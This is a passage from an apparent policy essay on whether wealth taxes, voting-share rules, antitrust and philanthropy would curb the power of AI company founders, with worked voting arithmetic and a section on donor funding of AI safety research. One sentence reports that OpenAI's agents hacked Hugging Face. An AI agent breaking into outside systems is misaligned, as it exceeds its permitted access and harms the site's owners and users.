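Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, raised another difficulty when he discussed Saez and Zucman's paper. He imagined a candidate at a fundraising dinner with the seven wealthiest Democrats in New York. He said a wealth tax might lower the price of a seat, but the same seven people would still attend the dinner.

Furman's example matters because candidates compete for donors' money, and a donor's rank may matter more than the amount. If every billionaire gave half as much, each would still be among the largest donors, but their donations would be smaller compared with everyone else's. A candidate who needed $50 million could raise more of it from ordinary people, and a billionaire who threatened to stop giving would be easier to ignore. The tax would probably do more to prevent one person from paying for an entire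 campaign than to reduce billionaires' access to politicians.

Furman also argued that the tax could increase political giving. A billionaire would owe the tax every year on a dollar saved, but not on a dollar given to a campaign. Without a tax, $1 million invested at 7% becomes about $2 million in ten years. Under an 8% tax, it becomes about $850,000, so an owner gives up much less by spending it now. Buying a yacht or a painting would not avoid the tax, because both count as wealth. Kopczuk also argued that the tax could encourage earlier spending on politics and charity.

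This effect might well outweigh the loss of wealth in the first few years, when the fortune is still almost as large as before. It should matter less later, when there is less left to give. An advocate who wants to weaken billionaires quickly therefore has reason to prefer a high initial rate.

### Design choices that matter for power

#### Where the tax starts

Sanders's 2026 tax starts at $1 billion and would have applied to 938 people at the start of the year, by Saez and Zucman's count. In Furman's experience, candidates spend most of their time talking to people with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, nearly all of whom would pay nothing. He thought people with tens of billions probably influence policy in other ways.

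A $50 million threshold would cover many more of the donors whom candidates meet. But Saez and Zucman warn that a wealth tax loses support if it starts too low, because some people who owe it will own a business or a house but have little cash. Those people would then press for exemptions that the very rich could also use. A high threshold makes more sense if the main worry is someone like Musk or Brin, who can single-handedly pay for a national canvassing operation or a statewide campaign.

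#### How steeply the rates rise

A single rate high enough to shrink the fastest-growing fortunes would quickly destroy slower-growing ones. Graduated rates partly avoid this by taking a larger share of the largest fortunes, so they are more likely to shrink a $900 billion fortune without also shrinking one of $2 billion. But they still tax two fortunes of equal size at the same rate, even if one is growing five times as fast.

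Kopczuk sees this as a reason to tax the income from capital instead. A 20% tax on each year's gain takes 3% of a fortune that earns 15%, but only 0.8% of one that earns 4%. This would put more of the burden on owners of exceptionally profitable companies, who may include many AI founders. But even someone who pays 90% of each year's gain in tax ends the year richer, so a tax on gains can slow the growth of today's AI fortunes but cannot shrink them on its own.

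#### How long the tax lasts

An annual tax needs many years to have a large effect. At 8% a year, an owner has 22% less than they would otherwise have had after three years, and 81% less after twenty. If a new government repeals the tax after three years, the fortune goes back to growing at its full return. Owners who expect repeal also have good reason to pay the tax for a while and spend money on getting it repealed.

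A very heavy one-time tax would shrink the largest fortunes before its opponents could repeal it. Kopczuk adds that a swift and unexpected tax on existing wealth does not discourage saving, because people cannot change what they have already saved. But he thinks governments would find it hard to surprise taxpayers and to promise credibly that they would never repeat the tax. New AI fortunes would also keep appearing afterward.

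#### Who counts as the owner

The person who controls wealth may not be the person who benefits from it. A founder can put shares in a trust for grandchildren and still choose the trustee, or give shares to adult children who leave all the decisions to their parent. If the law taxed each relative separately, it would treat $20 billion divided among five people as five fortunes of $4 billion. Under Sanders's 2019 rates, each person would owe about 5% or 6% a year instead of 7%. That is below the break-even rate for a 7% return, so the family's combined wealth would grow.

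Paine wanted his tax to make families split their estates. Splitting an estate to avoid the tax spreads power only if the children act independently, rather than voting and donating as the founder tells them. Saez and Zucman would add minor children's wealth to their parents'. They would also count a trust as the wealth of the richest person involved, such as a founder who still controls how the money is used. Sanders's 2019 plan counted it as the wealth of whoever had funded it.

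Such rules suit a tax aimed at power better than one aimed at living standards, because a founder who can never spend a trust's money on a house may still be able to use it to influence a government. The same reasoning would cover a foundation that its donor controls. Saez and Zucman would tax the foundation's assets as the donor's until the money was spent or the donor gave up control. Mankiw called this untenable, partly because donors like Bill Gates would reorganize their foundations to escape the tax. But if they did so by actually giving up control, the tax would have done what its advocates want. Tax officials would have difficulty telling an independent trustee from an obedient one, because they would have to judge from the outside.

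## Whether taxing people reaches power held through companies

A wealth tax too low to shrink a fast-growing fortune can still weaken its owner's control of a company, because the owner may have to keep selling shares to pay the tax. But many AI founders have far more control over their companies than their ownership stakes alone would give them, so the tax's effect on their power depends on how each company assigns votes.

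### How founders control more than they own

Shareholders normally control a company by electing its directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. If every share has one vote, only someone with more than half the stock can be sure of winning. Super-voting shares make it possible with less. Most of Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta, for example, have ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one.

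| Company | Holder | Share of the company | Share of votes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 13.4% | 60.6% | October 2026 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | about 42% | 85.1% | May 2026, before listing |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | under 15% | slightly over half | early 2025 |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | about 9% | 50.1% | November 2026 |

The Meta figures come from a company filing that Dina (2026) describes in *Zuckerberg would be 'paying to serve' under wealth tax, Meta says*. Musk's share of the votes comes from SpaceX's listing documents, which investingLive (2026) cites. The 42% comes from a Fortune (2026) article about a letter in which CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and two New York officials objected to SpaceX's voting rules. They thought the rules would give Musk 79% of the votes, but SpaceX kept every rule they criticized.

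Some shares also carry the right to choose directors. According to its *S-1/A*, SpaceX's ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board on their own, and Musk held 93.6% of them in May. If he sold some of these shares every year to pay a 5% tax on them, he would still choose most of the board after 50 years, assuming the sold shares lost their extra votes and the other holders kept theirs. Anthropic's founders could pay a 5% tax for more than 75 years before they lost their special share.

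### How a tax would change a founder's votes

A founder who owns 10% of a company in ten-vote shares, while everyone else has one-vote shares, has about 53% of the votes. If there are 100 shares, the founder's 10 have 100 votes and the other 90 have 90. In general, if all other shares have one vote each, someone who owns a fraction s of a company in shares with k votes each has ks/(ks + 1 − s) of the votes.

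If a founder sells shares each year to pay a wealth tax on the whole holding at a rate of t, the founder keeps (1 − t)^10 of the original stake after ten years. This example assumes that shares drop to one vote each when sold, as they do at Meta.

| Yearly tax | Founder's share of the company after ten years | Founder's votes | Support needed from other votes for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 53% | none |
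| 2% | 8.2% | 47% | 6% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 39% | 18% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 27% | 32% |

The founder loses their voting majority when their stake falls below one-eleventh of the company, which happens in the fifth year under a 2% tax and in the second under a 5% tax. The share price makes no difference, because the founder sells the same fraction of their shares at any price.

A founder without a majority of the votes may still control the company in practice. After ten years of a 2% tax, the founder needs only about one in 18 of the other votes to win, and some shareholders never vote. Even with a 5% tax, the founder needs fewer than one in five. But outside shareholders could now replace the founder if they were nearly united, which they could not do while the founder held a majority.

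These results leave out capital gains tax. If the founder's shares cost almost nothing and the founder pays the top federal rate on each sale, their votes fall to about 45% under the 2% tax and 35% under the 5% tax.

A founder who borrows to pay the tax keeps every vote for as long as banks will lend. If the shares return 7% a year and the loan costs 5%, ten years of a 2% tax leave the founder with debt equal to 17% of the shares' value. With a 5% tax, the debt reaches 37%. A 25% fall in the share price, like Nvidia's in November, would raise that 37% to about half, and the bank might then force a sale. Dividends could also cover a 2% tax, but the founder owes income tax on them, so the company would have to pay out about 2.6% of its value each year, and few AI companies pay close to that.

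A founder's portion of the votes falls when the company issues one-vote shares to employees or investors, and rises when it gives the founder more ten-vote shares. In the example, a single grant equal to about 2% of the company would restore all the votes lost to ten years of a 2% tax. SpaceX has promised Musk up to 1 billion more shares if he meets goals that include a settlement of at least 1 million people on Mars, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026).

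A company can also buy back and cancel its own shares, which raises the voting share of anyone who doesn't sell. If the company in the example canceled 2% of its stock every year, it would exactly offset the 2% tax. Gerut (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that buybacks helped raise Zuckerberg's voting share from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% today. But Meta now wants the money for AI and has not bought back any shares for four quarters.

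A wealth tax would not limit the power of a chief executive whose authority comes only from the job. Satya Nadella owns far less than 1% of Microsoft and Sam Altman has no equity in OpenAI, so a tax could take everything either man owned without weakening his position. It also would not affect control exercised through OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust.

### How Meta prepared for California's tax

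Voters rejected California's Proposition 40, but it showed how a company might respond to a wealth tax. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) describes negotiations between Zuckerberg and a committee of independent directors. The committee found that he was "not on the verge of losing voting control", but named the tax as one of the main things that could change this.

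By the formula above, Zuckerberg would have to sell about a third of his shares to lose his majority. Selling 5% would leave him with about 59% of the votes. Dina reports a figure of about 53% from the filing, but he would have to sell nearly a quarter of his shares to fall that far, so the estimate probably allows for more than the wealth tax.

In August, the committee offered to issue non-voting shares, but only if the tax passed and Zuckerberg had to pay it. He wanted an arrangement that would also cover similar taxes elsewhere. Under the final deal, due to take effect on January 19, 2027, every shareholder gets one non-voting share for each share they own. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his immediately. Gerut explains that the rest are "stapled" to his voting shares, so he can sell them only if he gives up an equal number of voting shares. But Dina reports that this restriction lifts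 on another 2.5% each quarter while he runs Meta, so it would be gone in eight years. In return, he has agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta is based, for those eight years.

Half of Zuckerberg's stake will then carry no votes. Leaving aside capital gains tax, he could pay a 5% annual wealth tax for about thirteen years by selling only those shares. Meta will also issue more non-voting shares each time its share price doubles, as long as returns average at least 10% a year. If the company does well enough, he may never have to sell any voting shares to pay the tax.

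A tax that never passed helped make Zuckerberg's control of Meta more secure. Meta says it had other reasons, and it does want to raise money for AI without diluting his votes. But that need was not very urgent, because according to Gerut, Meta could have sold about $700 billion of ordinary stock before he lost his majority.

Google issued non-voting shares in 2014, and Facebook (now Meta) tried to do the same in 2016 so that Zuckerberg could give stock away and keep his votes. Shareholders sued. Fortune (2016) reported that the lawsuit had revealed text messages between Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen, then a director, about the plan. Facebook abandoned the plan in 2017. Lawsuits may therefore stop some of these arrangements, but founders can set them up before a company lists its shares.

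A government could respond by taxing founders on their share of the votes instead of the value of their shares. Gioino reports that Proposition 40 would have taxed Zuckerberg on the 13% of Meta he owns. *Why Silicon Valley is really talking about fleeing California*, a web article that draws on the New York Post, claims that the proposition would have taxed votes, but that seems to be wrong, at least for Meta. If a 5% tax did treat the founder in the example as owning 53% of the company, the first year's bill would come to about a quarter of the founder's shares, so the founder would have a strong reason to give up the extra votes.

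### Corporate power as the real target

In *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease*, University of Cambridge professor Marquis (2026) calls wealth taxes justified and overdue, but argues that wealth will keep flowing to the same few people until governments confront corporate power directly. The economist William Lazonick, whose views appear in a Common Dreams article, likewise thinks that taxing individual fortunes treats a symptom. In *Taxing the wealthy won’t reduce their power*, Schrager (2026) also argues that wealth taxes would not reduce the power of the rich, but unlike Marquis, she opposes them altogether.

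The argument is especially strong for AI companies. If Zuckerberg sold every share he owned, Meta would have the same users, data centers and lobbyists the next day. A wealth tax can change who controls a company, but it does little to reduce the company's power, which governments can limit more directly in several ways.

#### Antitrust

Antitrust law lets governments block mergers and break up companies. This can make customers and the state less dependent on any one firm, but it may not make the owners poorer. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller kept shares in all the pieces and got richer as their prices rose. If a court split an AI company and every piece kept the same voting rules, the founder would control all of them.

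Courts have also been reluctant to order breakups. In 2025, one federal judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and another rejected the government's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta.

Founder control may make companies more willing to break antitrust law. An article on ProMarket, a University of Chicago website about competition, argues that tech executives can ignore shareholders' complaints partly because of super-voting shares. It cites a lawsuit in which Alphabet's shareholders accused the directors of failing in their duties by letting the company repeatedly break antitrust law. Alphabet settled, so no court ruled on the accusation.

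#### Limits on super-voting shares

Another ProMarket article calls for a ban on harmful super-voting structures, along with tax reform and stronger antitrust enforcement. Giving every Meta share one vote would cut Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 61% to about 13% without taking any of his money. Under the present rules, a 5% wealth tax would take more than forty years to do the same.

Shareholders can propose this, but they cannot pass it without the founder. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* presents a proposal to phase out the extra votes over about seven years. Even if every ordinary share represented at the May 2026 annual meeting had backed such a proposal, it would have received only 34% of the votes, based on attendance figures in Boardroom Alpha's copy of a Meta filing. Only lawmakers or stock exchanges could force the change. According to Boardroom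 Alpha, Meta's management argues that the present structure lets the company focus on the long term and that its independent directors provide enough oversight.

Equal votes per share would make founders answer to shareholders, not to the public. Large investment funds would gain much of the power, and they might want Meta to lobby just as hard.

#### Public-interest duties and AI regulation

A law could require directors to consider people other than shareholders, as directors of public benefit corporations like Anthropic already must. But in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a big enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a member of the public harmed by an AI model cannot.

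Rules on what AI companies may do, such as New York's RAISE Act, are more direct than a wealth tax. They apply equally to a founder with $200 billion, a hired chief executive and a non-profit board. But they leave personal fortunes untouched, so they do not limit the political use of money people have already made.

### Who pays to resist these measures

Supporters of a wealth tax can reply that rich people use their fortunes to fight all of these measures. Krugman argues that billionaires' political power helps them get anticompetitive mergers approved and regulations removed. If so, a government that doesn't tax their fortunes may find it hard to pass the other measures. Jacobin's *The Rise of the Billionaire Lobby* (2026) describes the campaign against Proposition 40 that Sergey Brin and a few other billionaires paid for. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz spent their own money to oppose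 AI regulation.

But a tax on shareholders would not take money from the companies themselves, which can also spend on politics. Meta planned a super PAC to support California candidates who favor light regulation of AI, according to Stocktwits' *Meta Plans To Set Up Super PAC To Influence California Stance*. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $700 million a day, so in under four hours it took in as much as Brin gave to the campaign against Proposition 40.

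Personal fortunes probably matter most in political fights that a company could not easily justify paying for. Meta can justify spending money to oppose strict AI rules by telling shareholders that the rules would reduce its profits. It would have more trouble justifying a campaign against a tax on Mark Zuckerberg. A wealth tax might therefore make the next tax on the rich easier to pass, but it would do less to help AI regulation or antitrust.

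The Roosevelt Institute (2024) suggests that higher taxes could also support antitrust policy. If controlling owners kept less of the profit from dominating a market, they might try less hard to dominate it. The institute calls this plausible but says it needs more research. Taxes would work poorly on founders who care more about control than money, as some of Zuckerberg's demands suggest he does.

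### The conflict with founder control

The professors who designed California's tax tried to reassure founders. SFGATE's *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things* quotes them saying it would "slightly dilute" owners' stakes and that nothing of substance would change in how Meta operated. This is a good reply to people who want founders to stay in charge, but those who want the tax to limit founders' power over their companies have reason to look for a stronger measure.

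A tax that loosens founders' control more is a better check on their power, but it also makes the objection about mission-driven labs more serious. In the worked example, the founder can easily stay in charge after ten years of a 2% tax, but after ten years of a 10% tax needs almost a third of the other votes to do so. Shareholders could then remove a careful founder as well as a reckless one.

A wealth tax would also reduce these founders' control at different rates, regardless of which of them would handle AI more safely. Without Meta's new non-voting shares, Zuckerberg would lose his majority there after about eight years of a 5% tax, while Musk could go on choosing most of SpaceX's board for decades. The difference comes from the companies' voting rules.

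A government could avoid part of this conflict by dealing with money and votes separately. A wealth tax that let founders keep their votes would still reduce what they can spend on politics. A separate law could end super-voting rights after, say, seven years unless the other shareholders agreed to extend them. A careful founder might win that vote, but supporters of founder control distrust outside shareholders and so would probably object to letting them decide.

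## Whether giving a fortune away reduces its owner's power

Founders can also give their shares to charity. A donor cannot take the money back for personal use, but may still choose who receives it and sometimes keeps the votes attached to the shares.

### What donors give up and what they keep

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person or family, who can choose its directors. The Musk Foundation holds about $16 billion and has three directors: Elon Musk, the head of his family office and one other person. *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025. More than $310 million of that went to another non-profit that Musk founded, which runs a school in Texas. *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (Novaknown, 2026) reports from tax filings that in the year to June 2025 that non-profit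 received Tesla shares worth $407 million, sold none of them and spent less than $800,000.

Private foundations in the US generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. A foundation that earns 7% and pays out 5% still grows by almost 2% a year, so the donor and the donor's heirs can keep directing grants indefinitely.

A person can give shares to a donor-advised fund and still vote them. Such a fund is an account at a larger charity, such as Fidelity Charitable, which legally controls the money. The donor gets a tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, with no minimum payout each year. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million Anthropic shares, worth about $380 million at the offer price, into such funds. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei still votes these shares under proxy agreements, though they are too few to affect who controls Anthropic.

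Donors lose some kinds of power. American charities may not support or oppose candidates, so Musk could not move his foundation's $16 billion into his super PAC. A foundation and its insiders together generally cannot hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock for long. Donors can avoid these limits by using an ordinary company instead of a foundation, as Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, did in 2015. Such donors get no tax deduction until the company passes the money to a charity, but they keep the voting rights in their shares and can spend on politics.

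### Reich's case against foundations and for them

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, made the best-known argument against big philanthropy in *Just Giving* (2018). He calls it a "form or exercise of power", in a passage quoted by Inside Philanthropy, and thinks democracies should examine it as they would any other power. He complains in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy* that nobody can vote out a foundation's directors and no competitor can put it out of business. More than 90% of the roughly 100,000 American foundations have no website. Foundations last forever by default, so they may follow a donor's wishes long after the donor's death.

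Taxpayers also pay for part of every gift. Reich put the cost to the US Treasury at more than $50 billion in one year, a figure that includes deductions for ordinary donors. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Gilded Giving 2026* that the public subsidizes up to 73 cents of each dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives. The law caps the income tax deduction at a fraction of the donor's income, so a founder with a modest salary who sells few shares would get a smaller subsidy.

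Reich nevertheless defends foundations because he thinks they can pay for experiments that take decades and will probably fail. Companies and governments do this badly, because companies need profits fairly soon and politicians need results before the next election. If an experiment works, voters can decide whether the government should take it over. Stanford PACS's *Just Giving*, a summary of the book, calls this role "discovery".

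This defense fits only some foundations. Reich has suggested a minimum size of $10 million or $50 million, so that a foundation is big enough to matter, and perhaps a smaller tax subsidy. He also wrote that "a plutocratic tempering of government orthodoxy" might be better than none. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* replies that there are other options. A law could, for example, require large foundations to have some directors the donor did not choose.

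Another reply, *Money, Power, and Constraint*, calls the complaint about accountability too formalistic. Federal judges are not elected either, yet public opinion influences them. The comparison is only partly convincing, since judges must give reasons in public and a higher court can overrule them.

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that even generous and effective gifts can make citizens unequal, because donors end up deciding things that recipients or the public should decide. For example, before most parents in Newark, New Jersey, heard about Zuckerberg's 2010 pledge of $100 million to the city's public schools, he and two politicians had agreed on its main aims. Better test scores would not have answered Saunders-Hastings's objection, though they might have satisfied Reich. The objection is weaker when donors let recipients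 decide, as the charity GiveDirectly does by sending poor households cash to spend as they like.

### Charity that follows lobbying

Companies have foundations too, and some of their giving seems to be aimed at politicians. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) studied the tax returns of foundations funded by large American companies. It tested whether a foundation gave more to charities in a Congress member's district when the company's lobbying and the member's committees had more issues in common.

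It did, and the comparison followed the same company and district over time, so a company's lasting attachment to a place cannot explain the result. When a member left Congress, grants to the district fell and later recovered, as one would expect if companies had less use for an inexperienced successor. A non-profit with a politician on its board was also more than four times as likely to get a grant as one without, even among non-profits of similar size in the same state and field.

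A 10% rise in the number of shared issues was associated with only a 0.4% rise in charitable grants to the district, but a 6.4% rise in donations from the company's political committee. Assuming that all of the committee's donations were political, Bertrand and colleagues used the ratio of the two effects to estimate that about 6.3% of corporate charity was political as well, or up to 15.9% in other versions of the calculation. For 2014, 6.3% comes to $1.13 billion, about 2.5 times what corporate and other political committees gave candidates in a year, and 35% of federal lobbying spending.

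The estimate also assumes that a committee seat makes charitable and political donations more useful to the company by the same proportion. If the seat raised the value of political donations twice as much as that of charitable ones, 12.6% of corporate charity would be political. The study did not measure whether the companies got anything in return.

A tax on personal wealth would not reach this money, because companies own it. But rich individuals can use charity in similar ways. Michael Bloomberg gave away more than $3 billion in 2019 as he prepared to run for president, and more than 50 employees of his philanthropic organization then joined his campaign, according to Carver in *State-Sponsored Empire Building*. He lost the nomination, winning only the contest in American Samoa.

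### Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to prevent powerful AI systems from causing disasters. Their field has depended on a few rich people from the start. Musk paid for most of its first large round of grants with $10 million in 2015. Since then the largest funder by far has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose own foundation has no staff.

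In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. For comparison, the British government's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies in the field, has had a budget of about £66 million a year.

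A typical Coefficient grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Reich hoped foundations would make quick bets on uncertain ideas like this one, but he also worried about such unchecked decisions.

Some of these grants pay for outside scrutiny of AI companies. Redwood Research, which is getting more than $70 million over two years, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. But Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of this funding depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Moskovitz and Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a non-profit so as not to profit personally, according to Pollard (2026)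 in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That removes a personal motive, but if the non-profit funds AI safety, the field's budget will still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

AI safety has already lost one large donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who is serving 25 years for fraud. In early 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which got most of its money from him, announced that it would give between $100 million and $1 billion that year to AI safety and related causes. By September it had committed about $160 million. When his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Some groups that had already received money later had to return it to the bankrupt company.

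A donation has also given a funder a seat on an AI company's board. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then purely a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, took the seat. Open Philanthropy wanted to influence how OpenAI handled safety.

### The donor-funded fellows in Washington

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute, which had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner.

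Critics objected that the fellows were drawing politicians' attention to AI disasters and away from present harms. According to The New American, the AI researcher Deborah Raji thought Open Philanthropy was promoting the licensing of AI models, and said that licensing would protect a few large companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organization and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

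This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a donor who picks an organization that shares their views does not need to pick its fellows. But the critics did not show that the fellows changed any policy, and Congress has still not required AI companies to have licenses. Many congressional offices also had no one who understood AI, and without donors they might have relied even more on the companies' lobbyists.

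The dispute returned in September 2026, when Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* reported that allies of Anthropic were backing groups that warn about AI. That month, Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has ties to many AI safety donors. Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) notes that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the attacks began. In one poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Donors may have helped spread this fear, but a few dozen fellows are unlikely to be the main reason so many people share it.

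### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In October, Sataua (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledged shares would be worth about $79.4 billion at the price investors paid in the last private funding round. At November's offer price, they were worth $112 billion.

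The money could greatly increase funding for AI safety, but the founders promised it to philanthropic causes in general. If they put $79.4 billion into foundations that paid out 5% a year, the grants would come to about $4 billion a year, roughly four times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. If a tenth of the grants went to AI safety, they would add about $400 million a year, less than half of Coefficient's commitment.

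The founders may also change their minds about their pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing and recipients undecided. The founders cannot sell or give away most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. In 2012 Musk signed a similar pledge to give away most of his wealth during his life or in his will. From 2021 through 2024 he gave about $1.4 billion, while his fortune grew by hundreds of billions.

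Even if every founder kept the pledge, they would still control Anthropic. They would have 20% of their shares left, ten times what they need to keep their special voting share. Each would still have about $4 billion at the offer price, nearly 14 times what Musk spent on the 2024 elections. The pledge would reduce what they could leave to their children far more than their power over the company or their ability to pay for a campaign.

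Anthropic has put 5% of its stock, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. It has said it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). The company can still use other money for these purposes, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

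### Foundations under a wealth tax

A wealth tax that exempted foundations would let founders easily pay less and keep much of their influence. Under Sanders's 5% tax on wealth above $1 billion, a founder with $20 billion would owe $950 million in the first year. If the founder first moved $16 billion to a foundation, the bill would fall to $150 million, and the founder could still direct $800 million a year in grants. This would be a serious loophole in a tax meant to limit power, though supporters of a tax meant to help the poor might accept it if the grants went to poor people.

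Saez and Zucman's rule would close most of this loophole by counting a foundation's assets as the donor's for as long as the donor controls them. At a 7% return, a foundation that paid a 5% tax and gave away 5% of its assets each year would shrink by about 3.4% a year and lose half its assets in twenty years. But if the donor gave up control to trustees who already shared the donor's views, the foundation would escape the tax and its grants might hardly change.

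People who worry about AI disasters have a reason to oppose this. Governments have spent much less on AI safety than Moskovitz and Tuna have, and a tax could reduce private funding without replacing it. The Sanders tax would raise roughly $360 billion a year if nobody avoided it, and 1% of that would be more than three times Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2026. But Congress could already spend $1 billion on AI safety if it wanted to, and an administration that treats fears about AI as an enemy campaign seems unlikely to pay for the research behind them. Friedman's point about patrons applies here, although AI safety has few patrons and they mostly think alike.

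A tax would cost the field less if donors gave sooner. A founder who kept the 80% pledge within a year would lose at most 5% of the gift to Sanders's tax, while one who waited ten years would lose up to 40%. Coefficient argues that AI safety groups need money now, because organizations take time to grow and powerful AI may arrive within a few years. If a tax led donors to give sooner, it might increase funding at first.

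But AI safety could not absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. Coefficient says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time limits its grants more than money does. A donor who had to spend $16 billion in a few years would probably waste much of it or give it to other causes. A government could allow for this by exempting money that a donor has irrevocably committed to an independent organization, even if the organization plans to spend it over decades. The exemption would protect long-term research, but Moskovitz and Tuna could no longer redirect the money if they changed their minds about what AI safety needs.

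## Effects on investment, start-ups and innovation

Even people who want billionaires to have less power may think a wealth tax would harm the economy too much. It could affect investment in four ways. Rich people might save less, because each dollar they save would earn less after tax. Owners of private firms might take cash out of their businesses to pay the tax. Fewer people might start companies, because the reward for success would be smaller. The tax might also move capital to different owners, who could use it more or less productively.

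### When other investors can buy the shares

A wealth tax on an owner need not reduce a company's investment. Suppose a founder sells $29 million of shares to pay the tax, and a pension fund buys them. The money goes from the fund to the founder and then to the government, so the company has as much cash as before and can still build the data center it was planning. If it needs more money, it can issue new shares at about the same price, because most investors do not owe the tax.

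Outsiders know little about small private firms, so they will pay little for a minority stake. An owner who cannot find a buyer may take a dividend to pay the tax, which leaves the firm with less to invest. *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026) gives this as the reason Norway's wealth tax seems to have reduced investment in private firms but hardly affected listed ones.

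Buyers could also be harder to find if every billionaire had to sell shares at once. The yearly revenue from Sanders's 5% tax would equal about a third of what American households save in a year. People who bought the billionaires' shares would have less money for other investments. If the government used the revenue to borrow less, savers who would have bought its bonds could buy the shares instead. If it spent the revenue on higher pensions, the country would probably invest less.

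### Whether rich people save less

In theory, a wealth tax could make people save more or less. It lowers the return on saving, which gives them a reason to spend now. But people who want a certain amount for retirement have to save more to reach it.

Denmark once had one of the world's highest wealth taxes, with a top rate of 2.2%. In 1989 the government began cutting the rate to 1% and doubled the exemption for married couples. It abolished the tax in 1997. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2019) used the 1989 reform to make two comparisons.

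The first comparison was between couples who no longer owed the tax, roughly those between the 98th and 99th percentiles of wealth, and single people in the same range. After eight years, the couples had about 19% more taxable wealth than they would otherwise have had. The second comparison was within the richest 1%. Some of these people were already paying the maximum that Danish law allowed in total personal taxes, so the lower rate gave them no new reason to save. It did give the others one, and after eight years their taxable wealth was about 31% higher as a result.

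About a fifth of that 31% was money that the tax would otherwise have taken. The rest could be extra saving or less tax avoidance, and tax records cannot separate the two. Few people reported wealth just below the threshold, which suggests that avoidance was modest. Jakobsen and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated the effect on the very rich at 65% after thirty years.

A study of Norway found that households saved more when they faced a higher wealth tax. In 2010 the tax authorities began to value homes with a formula that treated each price zone differently, so similar houses on either side of a boundary could have very different taxable values. Ring (2024), in *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, compared households near these boundaries. For each extra krone of wealth tax, they increased their net financial saving by 3.76 kroner a year. They paid for most of this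 by earning more, often by retiring later.

The two studies covered different people. About 15% of taxpayers paid Norway's tax, and the average household in Ring's sample was close to retirement. A founder with $20 billion does not need to work longer to afford retirement. The Danish study is therefore a better guide to how the very rich would respond, though most of Denmark's richest 1% were over 50 and far from billionaires.

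Lower saving would help a tax meant to shrink billionaires' fortunes, but it could also bring the lower wages that Albrecht fears.

### Cash taken out of private firms

The main evidence on how wealth taxes affect private firms also comes from Norway. Between 2006 and 2009, the government raised the taxable value of homes by about two-thirds in total, so many business owners owed more wealth tax even though nothing about their businesses had changed. In *Illiquid Owners and Firm Behavior*, Berzins, Bøhren and Stacescu (2022) studied the effects on about 33,000 family-controlled firms a year.

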